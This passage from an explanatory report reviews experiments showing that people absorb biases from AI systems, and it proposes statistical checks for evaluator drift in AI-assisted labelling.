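People can also pick up errors from an AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built most of a feedback loop in the laboratory:

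1. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half were sadder, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these judgments. It said "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone, then did 300 more rounds in which they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs.

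When the new participants worked alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the classifier, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave those answers before seeing how the classifier had labelled the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copied its labels.

Other groups saw answers from people instead of the classifier, or heard a false description of where the answers came from:

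| Source of the answers | Source according to the researchers | "More sad" in first 50 rounds | "More sad" in last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No detectable increase | No detectable increase |

Both the AI's more consistent bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI seem to have contributed.

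In a second task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pulled their own estimates up by about 5 points over five blocks of rounds. People underestimated its influence, saying that an accurate algorithm had affected them more when the two had affected them equally. The accurate algorithm improved their estimates, so moving towards an AI's estimates is not always harmful.

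An important limitation for labelling is that participants saw the AI's judgments, whereas an evaluator comparing two answers normally sees only what the AI has written. Another experiment comes closer to the evaluator's situation. People chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Afterwards, people chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

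Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these changes lasted. They also did not complete the feedback loop by training a new classifier on the second group's altered judgments. Still, hundreds of consistent examples moved people's judgments within one session, whereas eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments barely moved opinions about universal basic income.

### After the AI is switched off

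Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether such errors continue without the AI. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, a rule that supposedly identified a disease. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each sample. It was right except on one type, with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, where it was always wrong. These are the error rates on that type:

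| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

A little under half of the extra errors in the second experiment, and nearly all of those in the third, continued after the AI's suggestions stopped. People who no longer had the suggestions also tended to follow the AI's bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Practising alone for 40 rounds did not protect people when the AI's suggestions began.

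Most participants, including 81% in the third experiment, had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so awareness was not enough to protect them. Some may have taken the suggestions as evidence that they had misunderstood the rule. Others may have stopped looking closely and been slow to start again.

Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the second phase followed in the same session and lasted only 25 or 40 samples. The results show that a bias can last for minutes after the suggestions stop, but not whether it lasts into the following week.

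Warnings help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the same researchers used a similar task and told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements mean the same, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following bad suggestions and absorbing the bias. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

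This matters for AI-assisted labelling, in which annotators see a suggested label before giving their own. The crowdworkers who adopted AI suggestions in the study by Schroeder and colleagues could see those suggestions as they labelled, so the study does not show whether they would have kept labelling as the AI did once the suggestions were removed. A case study cited by Vicente and Matute hints that professionals might. It describes clinicians whose decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions.

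### The study nobody has published

No public study seems to have followed professional evaluators through months of labelling while a developer trained a model on their labels. The experiments above either last a single session or follow people who judged many different systems.

The closest study is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), in which 63 researchers at Duke University each rated six research ideas written by an AI and one from a published paper. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted an AI judge to match these ratings and had it choose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100. A median of 23 days after the first round, the researchers rated the newly chosen ideas and rated the published one again.

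The researchers' ratings of the published idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10 (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the average may not have changed. Individuals were much less steady, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from their usual inconsistency. The adjusted judge agreed better with the first ratings, but this apparent improvement disappeared once Zhang and colleagues allowed for the change in the researchers' standards.

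The study had no group that rated only human ideas, so it can't show whether reading the AI's ideas affected anyone's judgment. It also involved only one round of adjustment, and the AI that wrote the ideas did not change.

### Checks that would reveal drift

A developer could detect drift by adding three things to its normal labelling: items that the same evaluators judge again, a fixed set of saved answer pairs, and a control group that hasn't worked with the system. Each possible cause should leave a different pattern:

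| Cause | Repeated and fixed items | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Labels change equally often in both directions | Same pattern |
| Fatigue | More errors late in a session, fewer after a rest | Same pattern if they work as long |
| Moving standard | More rejections (or fewer), but the same preferences | May move too, if they use other AI systems |
| Movement towards the AI | Growing preference for the system's kind of answer | Little or no change |

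When evaluators judge the same items again, the direction of their changes matters more than the number. Suppose they judge 1,000 pairs twice and change their choice on 250. If the changes are random, about 125 should go each way. A split of 150 to 100 in favour of the system's usual style would be good evidence of drift, because it is more than three standard errors from an even split. The developer must pick the repeated pairs at random, because if it repeats only pairs where evaluators first chose the persuasive answer, they will switch away from some of those answers by chance.

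The answers in the fixed pairs also have to differ in the traits that evaluators might come to prefer. If training rewards a confident tone, evaluators may start to favor that tone, but pairs in which both answers sound equally confident won't show the change. A good set would include pairs of an accurate, hesitant answer and a confident, wrong one.

As in a persuasion experiment, the developer subtracts the control group's change from the evaluators' change. If evaluators' preference for the confident answers rises from 50% to 58%, and the control group's from 50% to 53%, working with the system accounts for 5 points. When preferences are near 50% and each of the four percentages comes from N independent labels, the standard error of the estimated drift is about 1/√N. That is 3.2 points with 1,000 labels per percentage, so a 5-point drift could easily be chance, but 1 point with 10,000,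 which would make the drift clear.

A control group may be harder to find than the labels. Newcomers to Chatbot Arena were already stricter at their first recorded vote, presumably because they had used AI elsewhere. If a developer's chatbot is popular, people who have never labelled for the developer may still use it every day, and it may have shaped their judgment in the same way. Comparing labellers with them would then understate the drift.
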